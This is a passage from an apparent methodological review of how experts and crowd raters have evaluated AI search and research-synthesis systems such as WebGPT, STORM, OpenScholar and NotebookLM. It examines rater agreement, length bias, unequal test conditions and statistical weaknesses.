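| Biology | 3 | 53% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | – |
| Computing | 1 | 60% | – |
| History | 3 | 24% | 0.65 |

Xu and colleagues report that experts slightly preferred the model overall, at 61.8%, averaged across the seven fields. History had 15 questions and the other fields had ten each, so the preference falls to 59% if every question counts equally. If every judgement counts equally, it is 54%. With 75 questions, the confidence interval around 59% runs from about 48% to 70%, so the experts may have had no general preference.

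The differences between fields are much larger. In history, the Reddit answers were unusually thorough, averaging 356 words against about 85 for the model's. The experts may have been rewarding the length itself or the additional content. Across the whole study, they preferred the longer answer in 68% of pairs, so it isn't clear that experts are less drawn to long answers than WebGPT's raters were.

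The experts' agreement was fair to substantial by the usual standards, but their written reasons show why it wasn't higher. Two physicists compared explanations of how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once. One rejected an answer's analogy with ocean waves because sound waves vibrate along their direction of travel and ocean waves don't. The other preferred that answer because the analogy was easy to picture. These judgements are compatible, since an explanation can be both inexact and helpful. Separate verdicts on factuality and clarity might have shown that the physicists agreed on both.

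Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 that WebGPT's raters had written. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and WebGPT's raters 20 times. The experts based their verdict on completeness 12 times and the raters 6 times. WebGPT's raters cared more about conciseness and specific detail, while both groups cared equally about how easy an answer was to understand.

With samples of this size, the difference on factuality is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference on completeness could easily be. A gap as wide as 12 to 6 would occur about one time in eight if the groups were alike.

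Even the firmer result may not be due to expertise. The two groups judged answers to different questions from different models. The experts read answers from a model that couldn't look anything up, which may have given them more errors to find. Their form also asked them to quote and explain any factual errors, with a source if possible, and to say whether each answer covered every part of the question. WebGPT's raters didn't have to explain their verdicts, and when they did, they wrote 46 words on average against the experts' 174, which left less room to mention anything. A fair test would give both groups the same answers and the same form.

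The meaning of "factuality" also changed. One WebGPT rater objected that an answer called a type of chemical bond the weakest when its sources only called it weaker than another type. Noticing that the sources don't support the claim takes careful reading but no knowledge of chemistry. One of the experts objected to an answer's suggestion that blood thinners break down clots, which they don't. Spotting this error takes some medical knowledge.

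Experts can still make questionable decisions. One question was why people go bald on top but not at the sides. The model's answer listed a hormone and sun exposure as causes, while the Reddit answer gave only a theory about scalp tension. An expert preferred the model's answer because it gave more causes, and added that both had missed genetics. But sunlight isn't an established cause of this pattern, so the expert apparently gave credit for a cause that should have counted against the answer. Raters can make this mistake whenever they reward completeness without checking the additional material.

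### Which judgements need an expert

The expert in the baldness example noticed that genetics was missing, which is hard to do without already knowing the subject. It is much easier to see which of two answers mentions more topics. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) asked 420 online workers to compare answers of about 250 words and say which looked at more aspects of the topic (breadth) and which explained things in more detail (depth).

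Of the seven criteria in Gienapp and colleagues' study, the workers agreed most on breadth and depth. Agreement was 0.28 for each, on a scale similar to kappa's, compared with 0.17 for overall quality. After the researchers removed about a quarter of the workers, the least reliable ones, agreement rose to 0.44 for breadth, 0.45 for depth and 0.39 for overall quality. The workers' verdicts on breadth and depth also matched each other more than those on any other two criteria, so the workers may partly have been judging the amount of material.

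The researchers left out factual correctness because checking it requires comparing each answer closely with its sources. When three of the researchers judged 30 pairs of answers on which the workers had been divided, they agreed with each other hardly more than they would by chance. Even competent raters have little basis for choosing between two answers that are about equally good, which limits what better raters can achieve.

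Ordinary raters can compare how much two answers cover reasonably well, but they are less likely to notice an important omission or a plausible error. Expertise also comes in degrees, and Hwang and colleagues later found that people's judgements change when they assess answers to questions from their own specialism. *ExpertQA* (2023) had such people rate both the support for claims and their factuality. *AttributionBench* (2024) reports that 484 participants from 32 fields wrote questions for it and then evaluated the answers to their own questions.

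### Support and truth as separate scores

Besides ranking systems against human answers, *WebGLM* had 15 raters with master's degrees score each system on separate criteria, using all 272 of WebGPT's public demonstration questions. The raters saw every system's answers and search results in one table. Two of the criteria were yes-or-no judgements of whether everything in an answer appeared in its references, which *WebGLM* calls objectivity, and whether the answer was true.

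| System | Everything in the references | True |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, larger version | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| WebGPT, smaller version | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| Perplexity | 72.6% | 97.5% |
| WebGLM | 94.3% | 99.8% |

The two scores rank the systems quite differently. More than a quarter of Perplexity's answers contained something that wasn't in the references, but the raters judged nearly all of them true. A rater who followed WebGPT's instructions might have penalised Perplexity heavily for true statements without a source. The smaller WebGPT's answers were well supported but were false more often than any other system's.

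That second result is puzzling, because the raters also judged 99.8% of the smaller WebGPT's references true. An answer that contains only information from true references should normally be true as well, yet about one answer in ten seems to be an exception. The model may have combined true statements into a false conclusion, or the raters may not have applied the definitions strictly. The developers don't report rater agreement for these scores or describe how the raters checked what was true.

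The high truth scores need similar caution. WebGLM leads Perplexity on truth by about six answers out of 272, and that lead would disappear if the raters had missed a few more errors in WebGLM's answers than in Perplexity's.

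## STORM and OpenScholar: rating coverage and comparing with human-written answers

In 2024, two research groups asked experts to judge much longer texts than WebGPT's. STORM, from Stanford University, writes articles in the style of Wikipedia. OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), answers scientists' questions about the research literature. Experts scored both systems on coverage, and they also compared OpenScholar's answers with answers written by other scientists. The longer a text is, the harder it is to tell whether raters reward it for covering more of the subject or for looking thorough.

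### How Wikipedia editors rated STORM

STORM researches a topic from several points of view before writing about it. An event planner and a casual reader, for instance, would ask different questions about an Olympic opening ceremony. STORM finds points of view in the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on similar topics. For each one, a language model plays both a writer who asks questions and an expert who answers them from web pages. STORM then turns these conversations into an outline and writes the article section by section. Other researchers have since ranked it against newer systems.

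*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared STORM with a simpler system that searched for the topic, drafted an outline and then searched again for each section title. The raters were ten Wikipedia editors, each with more than a year's experience and at least 500 edits. Two editors rated each pair of articles from 1 to 7 on 20 topics, which gave 40 ratings per system on each criterion. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between the editors that is similar to kappa.

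| | Simpler system | STORM | p-value | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 3.25 | 4.00 | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| Interest | 3.63 | 4.03 | 0.077 | 0.35 |
| Coverage | 3.58 | 4.00 | 0.084 | 0.35 |
| Relevance | 3.93 | 4.15 | 0.347 | 0.26 |
| Verifiability | 3.85 | 3.80 | 0.843 | 0.39 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the difference in organisation meets that threshold, and it would also meet a stricter one of 0.01, which allows for testing five criteria. The editors agreed least about organisation, but averaging 40 ratings removes much of the noise.

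STORM was built mainly to improve coverage, but its advantage there could easily be due to chance. Shao and colleagues say in the abstract that 10% more of its articles were broad in coverage, meaning that 27 of its 40 ratings were 4 or higher, compared with 23 for the simpler system. They call such articles good, but in the editors' rubric a 4 means "acceptable breadth" and only a 5 means "good coverage".

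The editors preferred STORM's article in 26 of the 40 comparisons. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because pairs of editors judged the same articles.

An LLM judge gave nearly the opposite result. Its scores for 100 articles from each system differed significantly on coverage (4.88 against 4.70 out of 5) but not on organisation. Scores so close to the maximum left little room for a good article to stand out. The judge's input was also limited to 2,000 words, so the researchers cut text from the shortest sections of longer articles. That may have removed some of the side topics that make an article broad.

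### Faults the scales didn't capture

The most common complaint in the editors' written comments was about tone, which none of the five scales measured. Seven of the ten editors said that STORM's articles sounded emotional or weren't neutral, which is a serious fault in an encyclopedia. One editor counted 17 uses of the word "significant" in the article on Lahaina, a town in Hawaii. Shao and colleagues think STORM picked up this tone from promotional web pages.

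Editors also made eleven comments about irrelevant material or connections between unrelated facts. The article on an Australian football final, for example, had a long digression about the rock band KISS. In a separate check of citations, the researchers found a sentence about the importance of religion in Lahaina, but the cited source covered religion in Hawaii and never mentioned the town. Such errors are easy to miss because the place and the source are real and only the link between them is unsupported.

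This may be a drawback of breadth. STORM collected about 100 sources per article, and each additional source is another chance to make a false connection. On average, the editors rated its articles about as verifiable as the simpler system's. But when an editor preferred the simpler system and gave scores consistent with that choice, STORM scored lower on verifiability more than half the time.

Broad articles could also be incomplete, and six comments were about missing information. The article on LK-99, a material that some researchers had claimed was a superconductor, mentioned a simulation study but included too little about its analysis. The coverage scale didn't measure this lack of depth separately.

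The editors knew they were reading machine-written articles, and some praised or criticised "the AI" in their comments. Shao and colleagues don't say whether they hid which of the two systems wrote each article. All ten editors agreed that STORM could help them prepare an article, and eight thought it would help them write about a new topic.

### OpenScholar against other scientists

OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers and drafts an answer from the most relevant passages. It then criticises the draft, looks for missing material, revises and checks the citations. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) tested one version with a small 8-billion-parameter model and another with GPT-4o, as well as GPT-4o without search. These systems are now dated, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) presents a successor, DR Tulu, that searches in several steps.

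Twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote the human answers to 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. These answers averaged 290 words and cited six papers. Sixteen scientists, including those twelve, then compared human and machine answers, though nobody judged answers to their own questions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, and said which they preferred. The table shows how often each system's answer won, tied or lost against the human one, and the difference in coverage scores.

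| | Words | Papers cited | Won | Tied | Lost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 281 | 3.8 | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | −0.2 |
| OpenScholar, small model | 579 | 21.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | +0.7 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | +0.9 |

The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in *Nature*, reports that scientists preferred the small version's answers 51% of the time and the human-written answers 37% of the time. With 108 questions, the 95% margin of error on this 14-point lead is about 17 points, so the lead could be due to chance in the choice of questions. The larger version's 47-point lead is far too big to be due to chance in this way.

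Ai2's original announcement, *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024), gives the 70% figure for both versions together, but the paper gives it only for the version with GPT-4o.

Raters preferred the small version of OpenScholar to the human writers more often than the reverse, even though they rated its answers less relevant and less well organised. It scored higher only on coverage, so the raters must have cared a lot about coverage or about something the scales didn't measure. When Asai and colleagues read 59 of the raters' explanations, coverage was the most common reason, at 29%, followed by relevance at 23%. Only 9% mentioned citations.

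One to three scientists judged each pair. Asai and colleagues report agreement of 0.68 but don't say whether they corrected it for chance. If 0.68 is the raw share of identical verdicts, kappa would be roughly 0.4 to 0.45, similar to the estimate for WebGPT's raters.

The scientists spent an average of five minutes on each comparison. A typical pair of answers contained about 815 words, which would take more than three minutes to read. In the remaining time they had to give eight scores and a preference, which left hardly any time to open the cited papers. Asai and colleagues concede that raters may have paid more attention to the overall quality of the writing than to factual correctness or citation accuracy.

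The results for GPT-4o without search support this suspicion. An automatic check found that less than 1% of the citations in its answers to these questions supported the text. In a separate test, 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine didn't exist. The scientists still judged its answer at least as good as the human one in 46% of comparisons. A rater who had looked up the references would probably have rejected most of these answers.

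The same automatic check gave citation precision of 44% for the human answers, 43% for the small version of OpenScholar and 38% for the version with GPT-4o. Asai and colleagues think the check is too strict because it ignores citations in neighbouring sentences. But the check's results don't suggest that the version the scientists liked best was also the best supported.

### Whether length explains the preference

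OpenScholar's answers were two to two and a half times as long as the human ones. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports different averages from the journal version, with 1,447 or 706 words for OpenScholar and 424 for the humans, but the preference rates are almost the same.

The raters scored the human answers lower when the machine's answer was longer. Asai and colleagues print each system's score and its difference from the human score, so the human scores can be worked out by subtraction:

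| Human answers shown beside | Length of the other answer | Human coverage score | Human answers rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 281 words | 4.3 | 84% |
| OpenScholar, small model | 579 words | 3.6 | 63% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 716 words | 3.5 | 58% |

Adding OpenScholar's search to GPT-4o raised its coverage score by only 0.3, while the human score fell by 0.8, even though all three comparisons drew on the same set of human answers. The drop in the human score accounts for most of OpenScholar's advantage on coverage. Some of the drop may come from differences in who rated which pair, but the raters also seem to have used the 1–5 scale partly to compare the two answers in front of them.

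A short answer could lose marks in this way because it omits something relevant. A scientist who reads about four methods in one answer will notice if the other describes only three. The short answer may also lose marks just because it looks thin beside a text twice its length. The scores don't distinguish between these two effects.

To test whether length influenced the experts' preferences, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the answers that OpenScholar with GPT-4o gave to 50 random questions. The summaries averaged 333 words. Experts preferred them to the human answers, or judged the two equal, in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. The researchers conclude that OpenScholar's success is "not merely due to the increased length" of its answers.

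This is good evidence, although the researchers don't report wins and ties separately. The summaries lost 25% of comparisons, so half of all comparisons would have to be ties for them to have won only as often as they lost. With the full-length answers, only 7% were ties. The summaries also scored 4.6 on coverage, slightly higher than the full-length answers, which would be surprising if raters simply rewarded length. The summaries were about 15% longer than the human answers in the preprint, but shorter if the journal's average of 424 words is the right comparison.

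GPT-4o's answers without search were almost exactly as long as the human ones, but lost to them more often than they won. It seems that a language model's fluent style wasn't enough to win at that length, and that the material OpenScholar found by searching made a real difference.

However, a summary of a long answer differs from an answer written to be short. The summary can keep most of the topics while dropping explanations and repetition, so it loses more depth than breadth. OpenScholar's coverage scale combined depth and breadth in one score. Raters considered whether an answer drew on a diverse range of papers and gave enough information to understand each point, and, for the top score, whether it included important points that the question hadn't asked about. A rater could therefore give a high score to a summary that mentioned many topics but explained few of them well.

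In one of the printed examples, OpenScholar's answer contained both relevant extra material and padding. The question was how to cool the motion of tiny particles held in place by light. The human answer explained three methods. OpenScholar's answer added a version in which a machine learning algorithm adjusts the cooling force, but it also repeatedly mentioned how demanding each method is to set up. The rater gave OpenScholar 5 for coverage and 4 for relevance, and gave the human answer 4 for coverage and 5 for relevance. The rater preferred OpenScholar's answer but complained that it cited theoretical papers when discussing experimental techniques.

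The longer answers probably won mainly because they covered more, and their length may have widened the gap in the scores. A more direct test would be to pad the human answers to 700 words without adding information and see whether their coverage scores rose. Length may also have influenced STORM's editors. Shao and colleagues limited the articles to about 3,000 words but don't report the average length for either system.

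### An hour's work as the human standard

The scientists who wrote the human answers spent an average of 57 minutes on each. They could use ordinary search engines and databases of papers but no language models. They were instructed to start a stopwatch before reading the question and record how long they took. They had no stated time limit, and physicists often took well over an hour, but timing themselves may still have made the scientists feel some pressure to finish.

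For each citation, the writers also had to spend part of the hour entering the paper's title, database number and link, and copying out the passage that supported their answer. Asai and colleagues say they paid an average of $35–40 "per person". Each writer would have worked about eight and a half hours, so this was presumably an hourly rate. If it was a fixed fee for each answer, the writers would have earned more by working quickly.

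Asai and colleagues had asked for questions that the scientists wanted answered, not ones whose answers they already knew. This made the questions realistic, but a writer could be an expert in the field and still be new to the exact question. The printed instructions don't include a target length, the scoring criteria or a request for a complete overview, yet the raters scored coverage against the standard of a "comprehensive review". OpenScholar was better prepared for this standard because it checks its own drafts for gaps. The human writers might have written longer answers if they had known how the raters would score them.

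Scientists therefore often prefer OpenScholar's overview to one that a colleague in the same broad field can write in about an hour. This is useful because the version with GPT-4o took only a minute and a half, and few people have a colleague who will spend an hour on their question. The result doesn't show that OpenScholar understands the literature better than an expert, or that its answers are more accurate. At 290 words and six references, the human texts were closer to a detailed email than to a published review, although Times Higher Education calls them literature reviews.

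The human standard for STORM was much higher. Its articles were compared with Wikipedia articles on the same topics, which had an average of 90 references and which many editors had revised over time. An automatic quality rating placed these Wikipedia articles in a class that only about 3% of the site's pages reach. After finishing the ratings, each editor who had rated STORM's articles compared one with the human version. They found STORM's articles less informative overall, though one editor thought they had more depth. These were informal comments from people who knew which article was which, so they are weaker evidence than OpenScholar's win rates.

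The contrast suggests that the result depends heavily on how much work went into the human text. WebGPT's demonstrators, whose instructions resembled the raters', came closer to matching the model than OpenScholar's writers did. Researchers could test how much OpenScholar's lead depends on the hour its writers spent by telling the same writers how raters will score their answers, giving them a few more hours to revise, and repeating the comparison.

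## Twelve physicists and six systems: a rubric for one specialised field

Many of the scientists who rated OpenScholar knew the field but not the exact question. A 2025 study of superconductivity instead relied on a small group of leading specialists, who helped select the literature, wrote the questions and graded the answers. Researchers at Cornell, Google, Harvard and elsewhere put the questions to six AI systems. Venugopalan and Kim (2026), who helped run the study, conclude in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* that two systems working from a curated collection of papers beat four that used the open web. The study's significance tests support this for one of the two, Google's NotebookLM, but hardly at all for the other.

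### What the specialists asked for

Superconductors carry electric current without resistance. Most need extreme cold, but some copper compounds, called cuprates, superconduct at up to about −140 °C, and physicists still disagree about why. Thousands of papers support competing theories, so a good answer has to explain the dispute as well as the facts.

Twelve specialists chose 15 review articles. The researchers gathered the roughly 3,300 papers that these articles cite and used Google's model Gemini to separate the experimental papers from the theoretical ones. They kept the experimental papers and the reviews, 1,726 sources in all. The specialists then wrote 67 questions. Some had a definite answer. For example, one asked for the chemical composition at which a particular change occurs in one compound, and every system answered it satisfactorily. Other questions asked for the evidence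 behind a disputed theory.

The rubric had five criteria:

- balanced perspective, meaning that the answer considers different scientific views
- factual comprehensiveness, meaning that it has enough depth and omits no relevant experiments
- succinctness
- support by evidence, with links to sources
- relevance of any images

Experts gave 2 for good, 1 for OK and 0 for bad. Nine of them graded the first four criteria, each on a subset of the questions, and two graded the images.

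Unlike the MindSearch definitions of depth and breadth, the succinctness criterion gives graders a reason to mark down padding. But comprehensiveness combines depth and breadth in one grade, and no criterion is solely about whether the answer is true. In one answer, NotebookLM cited neutron scattering as evidence about how electrons pair up in a cuprate. The experts pointed out that neutron scattering doesn't measure this and that none of the cited papers mentioned it. They could record such an error in their comments, but the rubric doesn't specify which grade it should lower.

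Specialists can also change their standards as they work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who questioned a system about research papers adjusted their expectations as they learned what it could do. One asked misleading questions to see whether the system would go along with them. Experts who write their own questions can probe weaknesses that outsiders wouldn't think of, but their grades may depend on what they have already read.

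### Counting lines of evidence

One question was about the evidence for a "quantum critical point" in cuprates. At such a point, a change in something other than temperature, such as composition, would move a material from one state to another at absolute zero. Some physicists think a quantum critical point explains much of the cuprates' strange behaviour. The panel listed ten lines of evidence it expected in an answer.

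Graders could use a list like this to measure breadth by counting. An answer with four of the ten items would score 40%, and two graders who disagreed could identify the item in dispute. For the published grades, each expert instead gave a single score of 0, 1 or 2 for comprehensiveness. Other researchers have since used question-specific checklists on a large scale.

In the two curated systems' printed answers, the number of kinds of evidence depends on the counting rules. Both answers cite the cuprates' electrical resistance, heat capacity and response to a magnetic field. NotebookLM adds photoemission (electrons knocked out by light) and a limit on how fast electrons scatter. The other system adds optical measurements and neutron scattering, which it properly uses to study magnetism. By a simple count, each answer has five kinds. But NotebookLM's scattering limit comes from the same resistance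 measurements, so a stricter count would give it four. Three of the other system's five come from one group of cuprates, and a specialist might want more about the other groups.

The question asked for a concise answer, but NotebookLM used about 700 words for its five items, while the other system used about 300. Much of NotebookLM's extra length went to three competing interpretations, which add more to the answer's balance than to its evidence.

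According to the panel, the systems also missed important papers in the collection because those papers didn't use the words "quantum critical point". An expert would still recognise the experiments as relevant.

### Keeping only complete sets of grades

Not every expert graded every answer, so the researchers compared the systems using only cases where the same expert had graded all of them on the same question and criterion.

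A strict expert might give ChatGPT's answer a 1 while a lenient expert gives NotebookLM's equally good answer to the same question a 2. If neither expert graded the other answer, NotebookLM would lead by a point only because different experts graded the two systems. The rule discards both grades in such cases. In the remaining data, the same experts graded every system on the same questions equally often, so a harsh expert or a hard question cannot give one system an advantage.

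The rule is wasteful, because one missing grade removes the expert's other grades for that question and criterion. It also doesn't remove differences in taste. An expert who likes several viewpoints will favour a system that always supplies them, even when the set of grades is complete.

### What the grades show

The researchers built the second curated system themselves. It retrieved passages from the same 1,726 sources, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote the answers. The web systems were ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini Advanced.

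NotebookLM had the highest average grade for balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. The researchers compared systems with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the grades of two systems together and checks whether one system's grades tend to rank higher. The table gives the p-values from their supplement.

| | Balance | Comprehensiveness | Succinctness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NotebookLM against** | | | | |
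| ChatGPT | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Perplexity | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Claude | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.011 | <0.001 |
| Gemini | <0.001 | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Custom system | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.25 | <0.001 |
| **Custom system against** | | | | |
| ChatGPT | 0.067 | 0.61 | 0.056 | 0.017 |
| Perplexity | 0.014 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Claude | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
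| Gemini | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.030 |

The researchers write in their abstract that both curated systems did better than the others, particularly in giving comprehensive and well-supported answers. But the custom system doesn't differ significantly from any of the web systems on comprehensiveness.

On evidence, the custom system differs from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Claude, but it apparently scored below the first three and above only Claude. Every system has the same number of grades, so a smaller p-value generally means a wider gap. NotebookLM came first, and the gap between it and the custom system (p = 0.0000002) is much wider than the gaps between it and ChatGPT, Perplexity or Gemini. In the answers about the quantum critical point, NotebookLM lists twelve references, two of which are the same paper, and the custom system lists four.

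A curated collection was therefore not enough to produce well-supported answers. The researchers attribute the custom system's weaker text to its simple method of finding passages.

In the paper, the researchers describe NotebookLM as slightly better on succinctness than the web systems, but Venugopalan and Kim call it the least succinct of all. The p-values can't show which account is right because they don't give the direction of a difference. The 700-word answer to a request for concision makes Venugopalan and Kim's account more plausible.

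Only Perplexity and the custom system regularly returned images, and the custom system scored significantly higher (p = 0.002). It took figures from research papers, while Perplexity sometimes used artistic renderings. Neither found the figure the panel wanted for a question about the size of vortices, tiny whirlpools of current in a superconductor. That figure has a scale bar from which a physicist can read the size.

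### Unequal conditions

NotebookLM normally writes for a general audience, so the researchers told it to assume a reader with a PhD in physics, prefer experimental results, and include a "summary of major different perspectives or points of view". The custom system was also instructed to include different points of view. The researchers describe no such instructions for the web systems.

This matters most for balance, where NotebookLM's lead was clearest, because its instructions asked for exactly what the rubric rewards. ChatGPT might have done much better with the same request. The panel also found that NotebookLM sometimes went too far in presenting competing views. In its answer on electron pairing, it presented an early view of one group of cuprates as still open, although later papers in its own collection had revised that view. A grader who rewards answers for including several viewpoints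 could give this mistake high marks.

The web systems were also limited in which papers they could read. Venugopalan and Kim mention 765 open-access experimental papers that these systems could reach, fewer than half the number of sources in the curated collection. Part of the benefit of curation may therefore have come from access to paywalled papers, which is not evidence about the quality of the open web.

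Claude probably couldn't search the web. The researchers collected the answers in December 2024 and list Claude 3.5 as having web search enabled, but Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) announced the feature in March 2025, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison (2025), in *Claude can now search the web*, notes that ChatGPT and Gemini already had it. Unless the researchers connected Claude 3.5 to their own search tool, it answered from memory, which would explain why it did so badly on evidence. An earlier version of the study, *Testing LLM Understanding of Scientific Literature through Expert-Driven Question Answering*, describes the comparison group more cautiously, as models relying on "training and web search".

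Ordinary users couldn't easily have reproduced the winning setup either. The study used 1,726 sources, but NotebookLM's limit was 50 per notebook for free users and 300 for subscribers, according to 9to5Google's *Google One AI Premium adds NotebookLM Plus, 50% student discount*. The limit has since risen to 600 on the most expensive individual plan, according to Google's *Upgrade NotebookLM*. The researchers may have merged papers into larger files or had special access.

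NotebookLM differed from the web-search systems in its sources, instructions and software, so the comparison doesn't show how much the collection itself contributed. To measure that, the researchers could have given one model the same instructions twice, once with the collection and once with web search.

### How well the blinding worked

The researchers hid the systems' names, but some answers contained strong clues to their source. Only two systems regularly supplied images, and only one consistently used figures from research papers. NotebookLM's printed answers begin by offering a summary "based on the provided sources", and one includes a note that only excerpts were provided. If the graders saw this wording, any who knew the study's design could tell that the answer came from a curated system.

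Many of the graders probably knew the design, since physicists on the panel were among the study's authors. They had also helped to choose the literature. At least four reviews in the study's reference list are by its physicist authors, and appear to be among the 15 that defined the collection. An expert may consider an answer well supported because it cites familiar work. Google employees were also among the authors, and the top three systems on balance and comprehensiveness, NotebookLM, Gemini and the custom system, all used Google models. This doesn't prove that anyone graded unfairly, but ratings from people outside the project would have been more convincing.

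### Nine experts are not hundreds of independent votes

The Mann-Whitney test assumes all the grades are independent, but the same nine experts supplied them. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated studies of equally good systems in which each rater judged many texts. Standard tests that ignored this reported false differences up to eight times as often as they should have.

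In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own study, in which three people rated how well emojis from eight models captured the emotion in 290 sentences. The usual analysis found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When the researchers treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters, no significant differences remained. One model ranked first or last depending on which rater they left out. They calculated that reliable rankings would need 27 raters, and that adding sentences could not make up for having only three.

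The superconductivity researchers report no agreement figure for the nine physicists who graded the technical answers, so it is impossible to know how closely they agreed. They may well have agreed more than three people judging emojis, whose agreement was close to zero. But physicists who support different theories might have very different ideas of a balanced answer.

The researchers could use the existing grades to compare each expert's average for NotebookLM with their average for a rival, then count how many of the nine experts favoured NotebookLM. If the systems were equally good, all nine would favour the same one only 0.4% of the time. A split of seven to two or wider would occur 18% of the time, so it would be weak evidence that one system is better.

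The test also does not account for the same expert grading both answers to each question, even though the researchers had filtered the data to ensure this. This omission usually makes real differences harder to detect. The other error has the opposite effect, so their combined effect is unclear.

The number of comparisons is a separate problem. Of the 37 different tests in the supplement, 25 have a p-value below 0.05. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends testing first for any difference among the systems, then correcting the pairwise tests for their number. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 37, which gives a threshold of 0.00135, and only 11 results pass it. All 11 involve NotebookLM, and nine concern balance or comprehensiveness. Its lead on those criteria is therefore the firmest result in the study,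 though the correction doesn't deal with the repeated grades or the unequal instructions.

Medical researchers used a more suitable analysis in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes advice. They measured agreement between the clinicians who graded the answers, and their statistical model accounted for repeated grades by the same clinician. They also tested whether longer answers received higher grades, a test that would have been useful for NotebookLM.

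The choice of specialists can matter even within one field. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), eight materials scientists graded 20 machine-written predictions on seven criteria. The researchers compared these grades with GPT-4o's, first for the whole panel and then for the three most confident experts. Agreement with GPT-4o was higher for the smaller group on laboratory procedure, but lower on how to analyse the resulting material.

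### Grades that age faster than they appear

The researchers announced the journal version 15 months after collecting the answers. They acknowledge that the evaluation is out of date and that it is very hard to get enough of such experts' time to repeat it for newer models or other fields. Grading every answer once on the four main criteria takes 1,608 judgements (67 questions × 6 systems × 4 criteria), and few people are able to make them.

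The ranking is out of date. While the researchers were writing the paper, several panel members had already noticed that newer models handled text better, but had the impression that finding the right figures was still a weakness. NotebookLM has since gained a Deep Research function. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reported that the best models had little room left to improve on leading physics benchmarks when experts re-graded the answers. Solving physics problems is different from weighing a disputed literature, but the late-2024 grades don't show how well current systems do either.

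The questions and the rubric will stay useful longer than the grades. A new panel could reuse both, but its grades wouldn't be directly comparable with the old ones, because experts may expect more after using better systems. Mixing some unlabelled 2024 answers into the new batch would show how much the experts' standards had changed.

Specialists can also save time by preparing examples for a model to follow. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used 25 expert-prepared examples to guide language models in scoring how strongly each of about 18,000 superconductivity papers supported nine possible mechanisms. The overall pattern of scores stayed similar when they reworded the instructions or changed the model, though changing the model made the most difference. Checking whether the scores are right would again take specialists who know the papers.

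## ScholarQA-CS2: overall preference against separate criteria

The physicists in the superconductivity study graded separate criteria, but the researchers didn't report how much the physicists agreed with each other. Hwang and colleagues at Ai2, one of the institutes behind OpenScholar, asked a small group of computer science experts for both overall preferences and separate ratings. They also varied how well the experts knew the subject of each question. Two experts who compared the same pair of reports reached the same verdict only slightly more than half the time.

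ScholarQA-CS2 is a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores deep research reports on computer science. Developers usually validate such a judge by comparing its scores with people's overall preferences. In checking the benchmark, Hwang and colleagues asked whether that comparison can show that the judge measures the qualities it is meant to.

### What the LLM judge scores

ScholarQA-CS2 is part of *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), Ai2's collection of tests for AI research assistants. It has 200 questions from real users, half for development and half for testing. The judge, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores:

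- coverage (the researchers call it answer recall): the share of items on a question-specific checklist that the report includes
- relevance: the share of paragraphs that directly address the question
- citation precision: the share of citations that at least partly support the claims they are attached to
- citation recall: the share of claims that their citations fully support

The final score is the average of the four, so citations make up half of it. None of the four measures whether a statement is true or separates depth from breadth. The researchers added relevance because off-topic content was more common than outright invention in the reports they first examined.

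A language model writes the checklists by pooling candidate items and merging them. In a side test on 25 questions, the experts ranked these checklists against human-written ones and ones a model wrote from its own knowledge. The pooled checklists won 70% of their comparisons and the human-written ones 28%.

### Three ways of asking the experts

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts through the freelance platform Upwork and paid them $31 an hour on average. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree. Four were computer scientists, and the fifth was a mathematician who had annotated computer science texts before.

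For each question, an expert read reports from three of six systems. Two of the systems came from Ai2: ScholarQA and a small model trained on question-answer pairs from a live service. The others were Elicit, OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity and STORM. The expert awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed, and the researchers turned each ranking into three pairwise preferences.

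| | Random questions | Near experts | Deep experts |
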